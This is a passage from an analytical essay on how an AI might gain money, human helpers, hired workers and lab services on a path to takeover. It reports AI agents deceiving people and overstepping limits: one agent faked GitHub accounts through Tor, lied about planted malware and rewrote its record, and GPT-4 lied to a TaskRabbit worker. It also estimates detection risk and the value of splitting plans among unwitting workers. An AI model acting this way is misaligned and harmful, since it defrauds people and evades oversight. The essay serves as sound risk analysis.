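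Owners of the richest targets will probably secure them first, because they have the most to lose and can afford to keep checking. That leaves neglected systems and forgotten contracts, most of which hold little money. An AI could still fund itself by stealing from these for a time, but it would be competing with every human thief who had a similar model.

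## Can an AI persuade people to give it money or help?

Persuasion could get an AI past obstacles that skill at trading or hacking wouldn't remove. A donor who gives money willingly doesn't hire a firm to trace it, and a helper with a passport can open accounts that an AI can't.

"Persuading people" can mean changing what they think, getting one payment from them, or keeping them helpful for months. People give up nothing by agreeing with a survey statement. They do give up money when they make a payment, but it can be over before they have second thoughts. Someone who helps for months has to keep deciding to continue, and has time to check the story, ask a friend or lose interest. Wages would give a hired person a reason to continue, but an unpaid helper would have only belief or affection as a reason.

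Suppose an unpaid helper has a 90 percent chance of carrying on from each week to the next. The chance that they are still helping after 26 weeks is

0.9^26 ≈ 6 percent.

At 98 percent a week, it would be 59 percent, about nine times higher. An AI that doubled its success in first conversations would only double its number of long-term helpers. So a trial that measures people's opinions right after one conversation misses the weekly rate at which helpers stay, which matters most for lasting help.

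### Changing someone's opinion

The largest earlier trial of AI persuasion was *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, which *Science* published in 2025. Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and AISI, and his colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. The models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with facts and claims, but those messages tended to be less accurate. The trial didn't show whether a model could be more persuasive than a skilled human.

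Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which covers four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. An earlier version appeared in June as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with a human or an AI, without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured each effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

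| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI beat them, and it beat them again after coaching in which they practised against it and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

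The AI's advantage came mostly from how much it said. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 experimental conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well, and participants were bad at noticing false ones.

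Most of the effect faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. An AI might maintain the effect by talking to people repeatedly, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Getting one payment

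In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from Appco UK, a fundraising firm that had worked for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

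The donations are real money, which matters because changing people's opinions doesn't reliably change their behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which a conversation's effect on attitudes didn't predict its effect on actions, and messages full of facts were worse at getting people to act politically. For the donation experiment, they told Claude to concentrate on what each donation would achieve. The canvassers may also have been at a disadvantage because they had to type, while fundraisers like them usually talk to people in person.

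But the researchers paid people to take part. At about £12 an hour, a ten-minute conversation cost £2 per participant and gained the charity 21 pence. The researchers also provided the pound that participants could donate, and the charity was Save the Children, which most people in Britain have heard of. An AI asking for itself would have to find people willing to talk to it and explain why it deserved their money. The Bottleneck agents' mass emails to strangers earned nothing.

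About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. The single earlier conversation, whether with Claude or a canvasser, had no detectable effect on this second donation. Nobody had stayed in touch with the participants, so the result doesn't show whether an AI could keep a donor through continued contact.

### Truth Terminal and its $50,000

In 2024, an AI bot called Truth Terminal received a much larger gift. Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, had set it up on X to post crude jokes and thoughts about existence. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI and crypto, started following the bot and chatting with it. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* says the bot asked him for a processor of its own, $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings", and $20,000 to $30,000 for financial security.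 On 9 July, Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to a wallet address the bot had posted.

That October, someone launched GOAT, a memecoin, which is a crypto token whose price depends almost entirely on how much attention it gets. Truth Terminal endorsed it, and the price rose sharply. Traders owned nearly all the coins, which Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* valued at just under $300 million in total. The article put the contents of the bot's wallet at more than $500,000.

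Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) corrects the widespread story that an AI had invented a coin and made itself rich. Truth Terminal endorsed the coin but didn't create it, and Ayrey admitted that the bot was only semi-autonomous and often relied on human discretion. The crypto news site The Defiant also mentions human operators behind the bot, although it calls the agent "largely independent".

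According to the journalist Burt Helm, Andreessen's gift was apparently meant to help fund Ayrey's project. It was therefore partly a grant to an artist in New Zealand, who could spend the money or explain it to a bank. Truth Terminal shows that a bot's posts can attract a rich donor and move a market. We don't know how often this works, because nobody has counted the bots that asked for money and got none.

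### The AI Village's charity drive

The AI Village, a public experiment, gives a better idea of what ordinary agents can raise. Its organizer, AI Digest, gives several agents a computer each and a shared goal, and streams the results online. The *Season 1 Recap* covers the first 30 days, in spring 2025, when four agents worked about two hours a day to raise money for charity. They chose Helen Keller International, which provides vitamin A supplements, and later added the Malaria Consortium.

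The campaign's last-day appeal, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, lists $1,481 from 17 supporters for one charity and $503 from 9 for the other. The total of $1,984 was 28 percent of the $7,000 goal. That is about $76 per supporter, or roughly $8 per agent-hour of work.

As in the Save the Children experiment, the money went to respected charities, this time through a fundraising site that handled the payments, so donors didn't have to trust an agent with their cash. Many had probably heard of the agents through the experiment, and some may have given because they found it charming.

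A year later, AI Digest set newer models the same goal. Partway through, one of the agents announced in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026) that the group had raised $320 from 12 donors for Doctors Without Borders. The organizers had banned unsolicited outreach to humans, and the novelty had presumably worn off, so the smaller sum doesn't mean the newer models were less persuasive.

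### An agent that invented its own supporters

An AI can also get access from people, as an agent tried to do in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to retrieve protected data from simulated networks. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. These were nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

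In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and offer to change. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, explains that the agent believed a machine in the test network downloaded software from the project. It used a proxy service and Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to get past the sign-up checks on GitHub, which hosts the code.

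NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, a syndicated Reuters story, reports that the agent then used the name miraholt31 to propose a change to myNetwork, a network-scanning program. Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas looking for projects to put on his CV, found malware hidden in the change and posted a warning. The agent denied that the change contained malware. It then created a second account for "Lena Brandt", supposedly an engineer in Germany, and used it to agree that the change was clean and to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept.

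Demir wondered whether he had accused somebody unfairly, but after checking with Anthropic's Claude chatbot, he stood by his warning. The maintainer refused the code. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the attempt lasted 34 hours and that the agent rewrote the record of its changes when someone challenged it.

AISI had given the agent internet access and computing time, and had switched off the agent's cyber safeguards, as it did for the Zero Energy range, but it had not supplied the accounts or false names. The agent therefore got past an online sign-up check without a human sponsor, though GitHub requires much less than a bank does.

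In some runs, mistaken instructions led the agents to believe that the intended solution was forbidden, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. In a technical report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, AISI says it is uncertain how far the model recognized that it was dealing with real people. Constantin reports that AISI and Anthropic later found that the model kept going even after it was told that its targets were real. Anthropic replayed the situation with newer models, which started the same attack far less often.

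One failed attempt is weak evidence of how often such an attack would work. AISI thought that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented success. The agent needed just one person to approve one change, rather than months of someone's help.

A human attacker using the name Jia Tan spent about two years making useful contributions to XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, while other accounts urged its tired maintainer to share control. Jia Tan eventually got that control and used it in early 2024 to add hidden code that could let an attacker into other people's computers. An engineer found the code by chance a few weeks later, while investigating why his logins were slow. The case shows that someone can win lasting trust through text alone, under a name that nobody has connected to a real person. No AI agent described in published work has done anything comparable.

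### Attachment to chatbots

An AI might do better with people who already like it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored the model for paying customers within days. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that GPT-4o wasn't trying to recruit supporters. They think a smart AI that did try could achieve far more.

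The protests are good evidence that people get attached to chatbots and that this attachment can influence a company. But the protesters were asking for the return of a service they enjoyed, and complaining online takes little effort. Nobody knows how many of them would have sent the model money, rented a server for it or lied to the police. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests.

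Only a tiny proportion of users would need to be this devoted. If a chatbot had 100 million users and one in 100,000 would run errands for it, it would have 1,000 helpers. But the chatbot reaches these users through a service that the developer monitors and controls. A copy that escaped would lose that audience and have to convince people that it was the character they knew, and any scammer could make the same claim.

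Romance scams are the best evidence that affection can lead people to pay more than once. The scammers often work entirely by message and keep victims paying for weeks or months. Americans reported losing about $670 million to these scams in 2024, according to the FBI. AI may be good at this too. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes a small trial in which people chatted over several days with either a human or an AI without knowing which. When their partner made a harmless request, 46 percent of those talking to the AI complied, compared with 18 percent of those talking to a human.

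That is closer to the old argument than the political experiments are, because it tests compliance after a relationship has begun. But the relationship lasted only a few days, and a harmless request is much easier to grant than one that might make a person lose their savings or job.

### What gives the AI away

Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that an AI pretending to be human has to give up some of its persuasive power, because no person can type 294 words in under a second. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, participants found it more human, but it lost its lead over the best debaters. An AI that was open about being an AI could keep its speed.

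Lies about policy seldom exposed the AI in those conversations, but Demir could check the myNetwork code himself. Requests for serious help often contain something a person can check, such as a file, an address or a company registration. AISI's staff noticed the attack when their security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor on 28 July, about three days after the unauthorized activity began, and they stopped all the runs within an hour. A hosted model's private reasoning could also expose it. The Record reports that the smaller model that summarizes Mythos 5's reasoning apparently refused to continue at one point because the plans involved social engineering, or tricking people into giving access.

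People who say no are another danger for the AI. Suppose 1 percent of the people it asks agree to help and 1 percent report it to someone who can intervene. It has to ask about 100 people to find one helper, and the chance that none of them reports it is

0.99^100 ≈ 37 percent.

To get ten helpers, the AI has to ask about 1,000 people, and the chance that nobody reports it falls to roughly 1 in 23,000. An innocent-sounding request would produce fewer reports. For example, the forum founder who posted a message for a Bottleneck agent had no reason to report anything. Devoted users would also help the AI stay hidden, because it could ask them instead of strangers.

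### Does it matter if people know it is an AI?

Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether they were talking to an AI, so their experiments can't show whether disclosure would have changed the results. They cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. That research was about opinions, and a reader can accept a good argument without trusting whoever made it.

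People may be less willing to hand over money when they know an AI is asking. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. A chatbot that didn't identify itself sold as well as experienced staff. When it said at the start that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by almost 80 percent. People have become much more used to talking with AI since then, so the effect may be smaller now.

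Truth Terminal and the AI Village show that disclosing that it is an AI can even help an AI attract donors, at least while an AI that asks for money is a curiosity. It is unknown how disclosure affects people's willingness to help for months. Concealment would probably get riskier with time, since discovering after three months that a friend is a program gives a helper a reason to stop that they wouldn't have had if they had known from the beginning.

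## Can an AI hire people to act for it?

An AI with money could hire helpers instead of relying on goodwill. The old argument gets from money to physical action this way, usually in half a sentence that equates paying someone with getting the job done. But an employer also has to specify the task, find a worker, agree on pay, check the result and correct any errors. A human employer can do the last two in person, while an AI has to rely on what people send it, mostly text and pictures, and the sender is often the person who wants to be paid.

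### The TaskRabbit test

The best-known example of an AI hiring a person is from March 2023, when OpenAI described a test of GPT-4 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR. GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

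ARC's researchers suggested TaskRabbit, provided the account and operated the web browser for GPT-4, which couldn't use one, although the story is often retold as an AI hiring a human on its own initiative. GPT-4 wrote the messages to the worker, including the lie. Checking the work was also unusually easy, because a CAPTCHA answer either works or doesn't. The test is good evidence that a 2023 model could deceive a worker about what it was, but weak evidence that it could have hired one without help.

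### A marketplace built for agents

AI agents can now hire people directly, without a human operating the browser, through RentAHuman. The software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched the site in February 2026. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) describes how an agent searches profiles by skill, location and price, posts a task, and pays when the worker has finished. Tasks have included checking that a shop's address exists and watering a tree that looks dry.

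Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 listings that were publicly visible on 20 February. Of these, 99 (32.7 percent) had come through either the site's API, which lets programs send requests to each other, or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to tools. The median pay was $25 per worker, excluding two joke listings at about $1 million each. Only 13 listings were priced in cryptocurrency, the kind of money an AI without a sponsor would be most likely to have.

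RentAHuman attracted workers easily. It reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, and the median listing drew 29 applications. Its revenue was small by comparison. On Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page, Liteplo claims 500,000 users and $20,000 a month in revenue after the first two weeks, or four cents per user per month.

Few of the advertised places were filled. Mehta and Deshkumar write that 97.4 percent of the listings were filled or partly filled, but they got this figure by dividing 295 filled places by 303 listings, and one listing can offer hundreds of places. The listings offered 12,049 places altogether, so the fill rate was

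295 ÷ 12,049 ≈ 2.4 percent.

Another figure in the same paper, 0.8 percent, doesn't match either. Nine listings, mostly social-media campaigns, accounted for 194 of the filled places, which leaves about 100 for all the other listings.

The fill rate doesn't measure reliability, though. More than half of the listings were still open, and somebody who advertises 500 places at a dollar each may be content with 50 takers. Completed jobs are also hard to count, because 35 of the 37 listings marked "completed" recorded no worker. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some employers took the work without paying. One of the two applied to a listing by following an Instagram page and sending a screenshot, and never got a reply or any money. But that was a single trial, and some employers may have given up and closed their listings by hand.

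A WIRED reporter, Reece Rogers, tried the site as a worker that February and wrote about it in an article that Ars Technica ran as *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, no agent contacted him even when he asked for only $5 an hour, so he started applying for jobs. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic for an AI start-up. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and then emailed him. He next took a job putting up flyers for 50 cents each. His contact changed the meeting point while he was in a taxi, and when he arrived the flyers weren't ready.

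Rogers earned nothing in two days. This is only one person's experience of a new website, but it shows that a willing worker and an agreed price aren't enough to get a job done. Adi had money to offer a man who was considering the job, but it pestered him until he found it off-putting. The flyer job failed because nobody had made sure the worker and the flyers would be in the same place at the same time.

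### Why a programmatic listing may have a human employer

The 32.7 percent may be higher or lower than the share of employers that were AIs. It could be too high because an API key works for anyone who has it, including a person with a short script that posts the same advertisement for twenty cities. An agent connected through MCP may also ask its user to approve each listing before posting it. The figure could be too low because an agent that operates an ordinary web browser looks like a human visitor.

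Mehta and Deshkumar found several further signs of automation. One account, which sometimes called itself "Claude", posted 20 listings a median of 28 seconds apart. Some listings told workers to submit results to an address that works only on the employer's computer, a mistake a person reading the listing would probably have caught.

This is good evidence that software posted the listings, but not that it decided to, since even a mailing program from the 1990s could send 20 messages in a minute. JURIST notes that the agent usually works for a company or developer who connected it to the site. Adi's flowers advertised a start-up, so a human business stood to benefit.

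A few listings do read as if an agent had thought of them. One offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, with the explanation "I need a body," and received 31 applications. Another was for someone to bring a cold drink to a man at the door of a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. Either might have been posted by an agent acting alone or by its owner as a joke.

Workers had even less information than the researchers about whether an employer was an AI. RentAHuman recorded the employer's type as "human" on 300 of the 303 listings, including every listing that came through a programmatic channel. An AI employer would therefore have been hard to detect unless it gave itself away, as GPT-4 nearly did on TaskRabbit.

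### What simple screening catches

The site might be able to detect a harmful task even if it can't tell who is behind it. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules to flag listings for signs such as requests to create accounts or continue the conversation elsewhere. The rules flagged 52 listings (17.2 percent), and the researchers themselves judged only one of these harmless. They saw no sign that RentAHuman was screening listings at the time.

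The true error rate is probably higher than the reported one, because Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after labelling the same listings. They would need to test the rules on new listings. Their counts are also inconsistent. The six types of abuse they describe add up to about 35 listings, but the rules supposedly caught 51 abusive ones. Keyword rules can also miss many of the listings they are meant to catch. In a later study of the site, rules written to spot listings that asked for proof of identity found only 10.4 percent of those that human readers identified.

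Some of the flagged listings could help an AI get around its lack of a legal identity. Eight sought workers to create accounts on other services, and one offered $150 for each verified account on a financial platform. It drew 35 applications, but there is no evidence that anyone handed over an account. An account bought this way would be in the worker's name, so the worker could empty it or report it, and an AI could hardly go to court to get the money back.

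### Checking work from a distance

*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined how employers on these sites try to confirm that a job is done. The audit covered 981 listings collected on 31 May 2026, all but one from RentAHuman. Two competing sites were almost empty. Removing advertisements and other entries that weren't tasks left 779 listings. Two people read each one separately, and a third settled their disagreements.

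Almost half of the tasks, 48.5 percent, involved doing something in the physical world. The listings asked for these kinds of proof, among others:

| What the listing asked for | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Written confirmation | 57.8% |
| Photo | 37.1% |
| Proof of the worker's identity | 30.9% |
| Video | 26.6% |
| Use of the worker's own account on another service | 24.4% |
| Work, availability or evidence on several occasions | 19.4% |

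YeckehZaare also scored each listing from 0 to 5 according to how much workers had to reveal or do, and 56.2 percent scored 4 or 5. A $10 job may require the worker to travel, record a video and give up some privacy. The scores reflect only the advertised requirements, not how much time or money workers actually spent meeting them. After accounting for how long each listing had been public, YeckehZaare did not find that demanding listings attracted fewer applicants.

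Of the listings from employers the site labelled as agents or bots, 75 percent asked for physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55 percent for employers labelled human. One would expect software to hire people mainly for things it can't do. But the labels are unreliable, the agent group had only 72 listings under 20 names, and YeckehZaare chose the comparison after seeing the data, so it is only a hypothesis that agents request such work more often than humans do.

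More proof helps an AI employer only up to a point. A photograph of a locked gate doesn't show whether anyone locked the other gate, and it may be a week old or the product of an image generator. A cautious employer could pay somebody else to go and look. If w is the wage, m the cost of the check and p the share of attempts that workers complete properly, an employer who pays for every attempt spends on average

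(w + m) ÷ p

for each good result. With a $25 wage, a $15 check and 70 percent of attempts successful, that is about $57, more than twice the advertised wage. The formula assumes that the checker is never wrong. If the checker passed half of the bad jobs, nearly one in five of the jobs that passed would still be bad.

Even an AI with little money could afford $57. The delay may matter more than the cost, and so may mistakes on tasks that can't be repeated. A worker who gives a tree too little water can add more the next day, but one who drops the only copy of something can't try again.

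### Andon Market

The fullest public test of an AI as an employer is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026. Andon Labs, which had earlier helped run Anthropic's office shop in Project Vend, signed a three-year lease, obtained the permits, and put an agent called Luna, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, in charge. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that the company gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit.

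Luna hired two full-time workers. It advertised on the job site Indeed, interviewed people by phone, and offered some of them work after one call of five to 15 minutes. According to Fortune, another agent advertised for a barista at Andon's café in Stockholm, screened the applications, held the interviews and made the offers.

Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It said that being an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because mentioning it would confuse people and put off good candidates. According to a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, when one applicant said she couldn't see Luna's face because its camera was off, Luna answered that it was an AI and had no face.

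Andon Labs was the legal employer throughout. It guaranteed the workers' pay and legal protections, and when Luna cancelled a shift, people at the company sorted out the wages. So applicants were accepting jobs with an ordinary registered company, whatever they knew about the manager. The shop doesn't show whether they would have worked for an AI that had only a crypto wallet, when they would have had nobody to sue if they weren't paid.

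#### Running the shop through other people's eyes

Luna was worse at managing people than at recruiting them. The day after the shop opened, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask someone to come in. It also scheduled too few people for a busy weekend, until the humans discussed the problem with it. When it tried to hire a painter for the shopfront, it chose one in Afghanistan, probably because Afghanistan came first in a menu of countries. It also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale.

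Luna made some mistakes because it saw the shop only through cameras and photographs. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum report that Luna kept mistaking an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asking a clerk to remove it. The clerk sometimes ignored instructions to check the back room because that would leave the shop unattended. He said it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist, though he also called Luna a decent manager who was flexible about time off.

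The café had the same problem. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon's account of how its agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, the agent suggested using the high-speed oven, and they told it the eggs would probably explode. The baristas eventually put its strangest purchases on a shelf for customers to see.

In each case the workers did much of the error correction without anyone having to specify it in advance. They knew what a café was for, so they could see that an instruction was silly. Common sense didn't help when the staff lacked authority. Two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy mugs at Andon Market while Luna was offline, but the employee in the shop wasn't allowed to take payment. The visitors spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna, and the mugs arrived broken.

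It's not entirely clear how independent Luna was. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice 13 days after the opening, says Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks Andon's staff for help when a tool breaks. This is weak evidence, since a model's description of its own work can be wrong. After a later visit, an SFGATE reporter wrote that humans still had to approve anything Luna decided. Luna probably placed routine orders without approval, while people reviewed serious matters.

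#### The dismissal

In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the worker had also bought snacks with the company card after Luna withdrew permission.

Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier, but the handbook was no longer in its memory. It didn't act on the worker's lateness until people at Andon Labs asked it to look for its rules and consider whether they were still a good fit for the job. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that Luna first suggested a formal warning, then recommended dismissal. Humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

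The Next Web and Ynetnews describe months of escalating warnings and extra training beforehand, but *The AI Manager Wrote the Rule* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that Luna issued no warning. All three agree that a human had to raise the subject. Luna then rushed to fill the vacancy and recommended a candidate who had already missed one interview.

Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs thinks a human boss would have dismissed the worker much sooner. He worries more about future models, which companies are training to pursue goals more ruthlessly. For an AI acting alone, the memory failure would be the immediate problem. Better software could probably fix it, but until then an unsupervised agent might keep paying for shifts nobody worked.

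#### What it cost

In *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna told KTVU that it could make a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Its balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,200 by August, and to about $60,000 by mid-September.

The real loss was probably larger, because the published balance probably leaves out some costs. The SFGATE reporter, whom Slashdot quotes, wrote that revenue lagged far behind the cost of running the model. Even if sales had covered that cost, five months' rent at $7,500 a month would account for $37,500, nearly the whole fall in the balance, leaving almost nothing for two full-time wages and the shop's stock.

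Luna lost money, but it did get a shop painted, staffed and open. But it had a lease, a legal employer and people to call when something broke. No published trial has tested how much of the hiring would still work without these.

### Dividing a plan among strangers

Workers can refuse a task that is obviously harmful, and some would report it. Writers who worry about AI employers point out that an AI could get around this by dividing a plan into tasks that each look innocent. One automated system posted seven listings on RentAHuman for people to phone an organization, such as a public library, and report details like its opening hours. The system may well have been a harmless directory service, but a caller had no way to know, because the request would have been the same whatever its purpose.

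Mehta and Deshkumar sketch several scenarios in which such tasks could form part of a fraud without the workers knowing about each other. They didn't observe an AI carrying one out. They also mention that workers could become accessories to something they don't understand.

Human conspirators have used unwitting workers. In 2017, two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died soon afterwards. Both said they thought they were filming a prank for a television show. Malaysian police arrested the women within days of his death, but several North Korean suspects had already left the country. The recruiters had met the women in person, though, and paid them to perform harmless pranks beforehand, so they could watch these rehearsals and see what needed correcting.

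Recruiting by text alone can also lead to serious harm. In March 2024, arsonists burned a warehouse in London that held supplies for Ukraine. Their organizer had taken the job over the messaging app Telegram from a contact in Russia's Wagner Group. The men knew they were committing a crime. They set the fire before the contact had approved it, and he complained that they could have done more damage with better coordination. Police arrested the organizer within about a month.

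Splitting a plan makes that kind of coordination harder. If a plan has ten parts, each with a 90 percent chance of success, and all of them have to work, the whole plan succeeds

0.9^10 ≈ 35 percent

of the time. Hiring two people for each part would raise this to about 90 percent, provided that their failures were independent and a spare attempt did no harm. But the plan would then involve 20 people. If each had a 2 percent chance of becoming suspicious and telling someone, the chance of at least one report would rise from 18 to 33 percent. Whether splitting makes a plan safer for its author depends on how much less suspicious each piece looks than the whole, and nobody has measured that for AI employers.

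The parts also have to fit together. One worker's delay can make another's work useless, as happened to Rogers when the flyers were missing, and workers who don't know about each other can't agree on a new time. Checking the work also gets harder, because each photograph may show a finished task even when the tasks don't fit together.

Secrecy also makes it harder for workers to catch an AI's mistakes. The baristas in Stockholm could stop their manager from cooking eggs in the wrong oven because they knew it was trying to run a café. A worker who doesn't know the purpose of a task will follow mistaken instructions as carefully as correct ones, so an AI that hides its purpose has to get many more details right by itself.

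## Can an AI order laboratory work, manufactured goods or robots?

An AI that wants a complicated physical job done can order it from a laboratory or factory instead of directing strangers one by one. These suppliers already have trained staff, equipment and quality checks. The customer sends a specification and gets back data or a parcel. The best-known story of an AI gaining physical power relies on such an order.

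### The mail-order DNA scenario

Yudkowsky told the story in his 2008 chapter, and MIRI's *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* repeats it:

1. The AI works out how proteins fold, well enough to write DNA sequences whose proteins do particular jobs together.
2. It emails the sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order and send out the results by courier.
3. It finds someone online whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into receiving the vials and mixing their contents.
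4. The proteins form a crude molecular machine that takes instructions from outside, perhaps as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker.
5. This machine builds a better one, and so on, until the AI has molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things from individual molecules or atoms.

The laboratories in the second step were real, and some advertised a 72-hour turnaround. Yudkowsky imagined the whole sequence might take about a week. He presented it only as a route he had thought of, and expected a faster and smarter mind to find a better one. So a flaw in one step doesn't refute his general claim, but no one can check the better route without a description of it.

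The scenario makes four separate assumptions:

- The AI gets the design right without doing any experiments.
- A supplier makes the DNA for a customer it has never met.
- The helper, who doesn't know what the vials are for, assembles the product competently.
- The product works, which requires that a machine of this kind is possible at all.

### What protein-structure prediction has eased

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In 2008, predicting the shape from the order of the molecules was a famous unsolved problem. In 2020, DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted many shapes about as accurately as laboratory measurements, and two of its developers later shared a Nobel prize.

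AlphaFold, a narrow program, has already solved much of the protein folding problem, and researchers everywhere can use its results. The scenario treats folding as a problem that an AI solves shortly before it takes over. *Risk overview of AI in bio research* points out that AlphaFold doesn't plan anything and just makes human researchers more productive. The ability to predict folding would alone give an AI little advantage, as in the parody about arithmetic over the telephone.

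AlphaFold also provides only part of what is needed to get from a gene to a working protein, because proteins can bind loosely to others and change shape as they work. According to the National Academies' *Charting a Responsible Future in AI and Biosecurity* (2023), structure prediction works because natural proteins reuse a limited set of patterns. It may work less well for the parts of a molecular machine unlike any in nature.

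An AI in Yudkowsky's scenario would have to work in the other direction, from the job a protein must do to a shape and then to a sequence. Programs can do this for some simple jobs. Watson and colleagues (2023), in *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion*, designed proteins to stick to chosen targets, and 19 percent of the designs worked in the laboratory, far more than with earlier methods. Someone who ordered 20 such designs would probably get several that worked, but would have to test them to find out which.

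A machine made of several new parts would be much harder to get right without testing. If it had five parts, each with an independent 19 percent chance of working, the chance that all five worked would be

0.19^5 ≈ 0.00025, or about 1 in 4,000.

Sticking to a target is also much simpler than taking instructions from a loudspeaker. A more capable designer would be more likely to succeed, but nobody knows how much more likely, because some of the difficulty may come from missing measurements rather than a lack of thought.

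Structure prediction has therefore made the first assumption easier to meet but hasn't removed it, and it doesn't help with the other three. An AI could make up for uncertain designs by ordering many versions of each part, but somebody would have to test them. It would need a laboratory that accepts orders for experiments as well as one that ships DNA.

### How contract and remote laboratories take orders

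A contract research organization does experiments for other people. The customer describes the work, the company's scientists decide whether they can do it, and the two sides agree on a price and sign a contract. The customer may have to send samples. Staff then do the experiment and return the data.

A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that customers use through software. Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, sells access to its cloud laboratory in Boston through its contract research services. Each instrument there sits on its own cart, and robotic arms and a track carry plastic plates of tiny wells from one cart to the next.

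Robots need a more exact order than a scientist does. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe how an AI model placed orders with this laboratory:

1. The model writes a file that lists the ingredients and volumes for every well on a plate.
2. A checking program rejects the file if it calls for an ingredient that the laboratory doesn't stock, breaks a volume limit, or leaves out the required controls and repeats.
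3. Ginkgo's software turns an approved file into instructions for the robots.
4. The robots run the experiment, and the measurements go back to the model.

The researchers asked the model for twice as many designs as they needed because some would fail the checks. Language models are well suited to writing such a file, which a human customer would probably find tedious.

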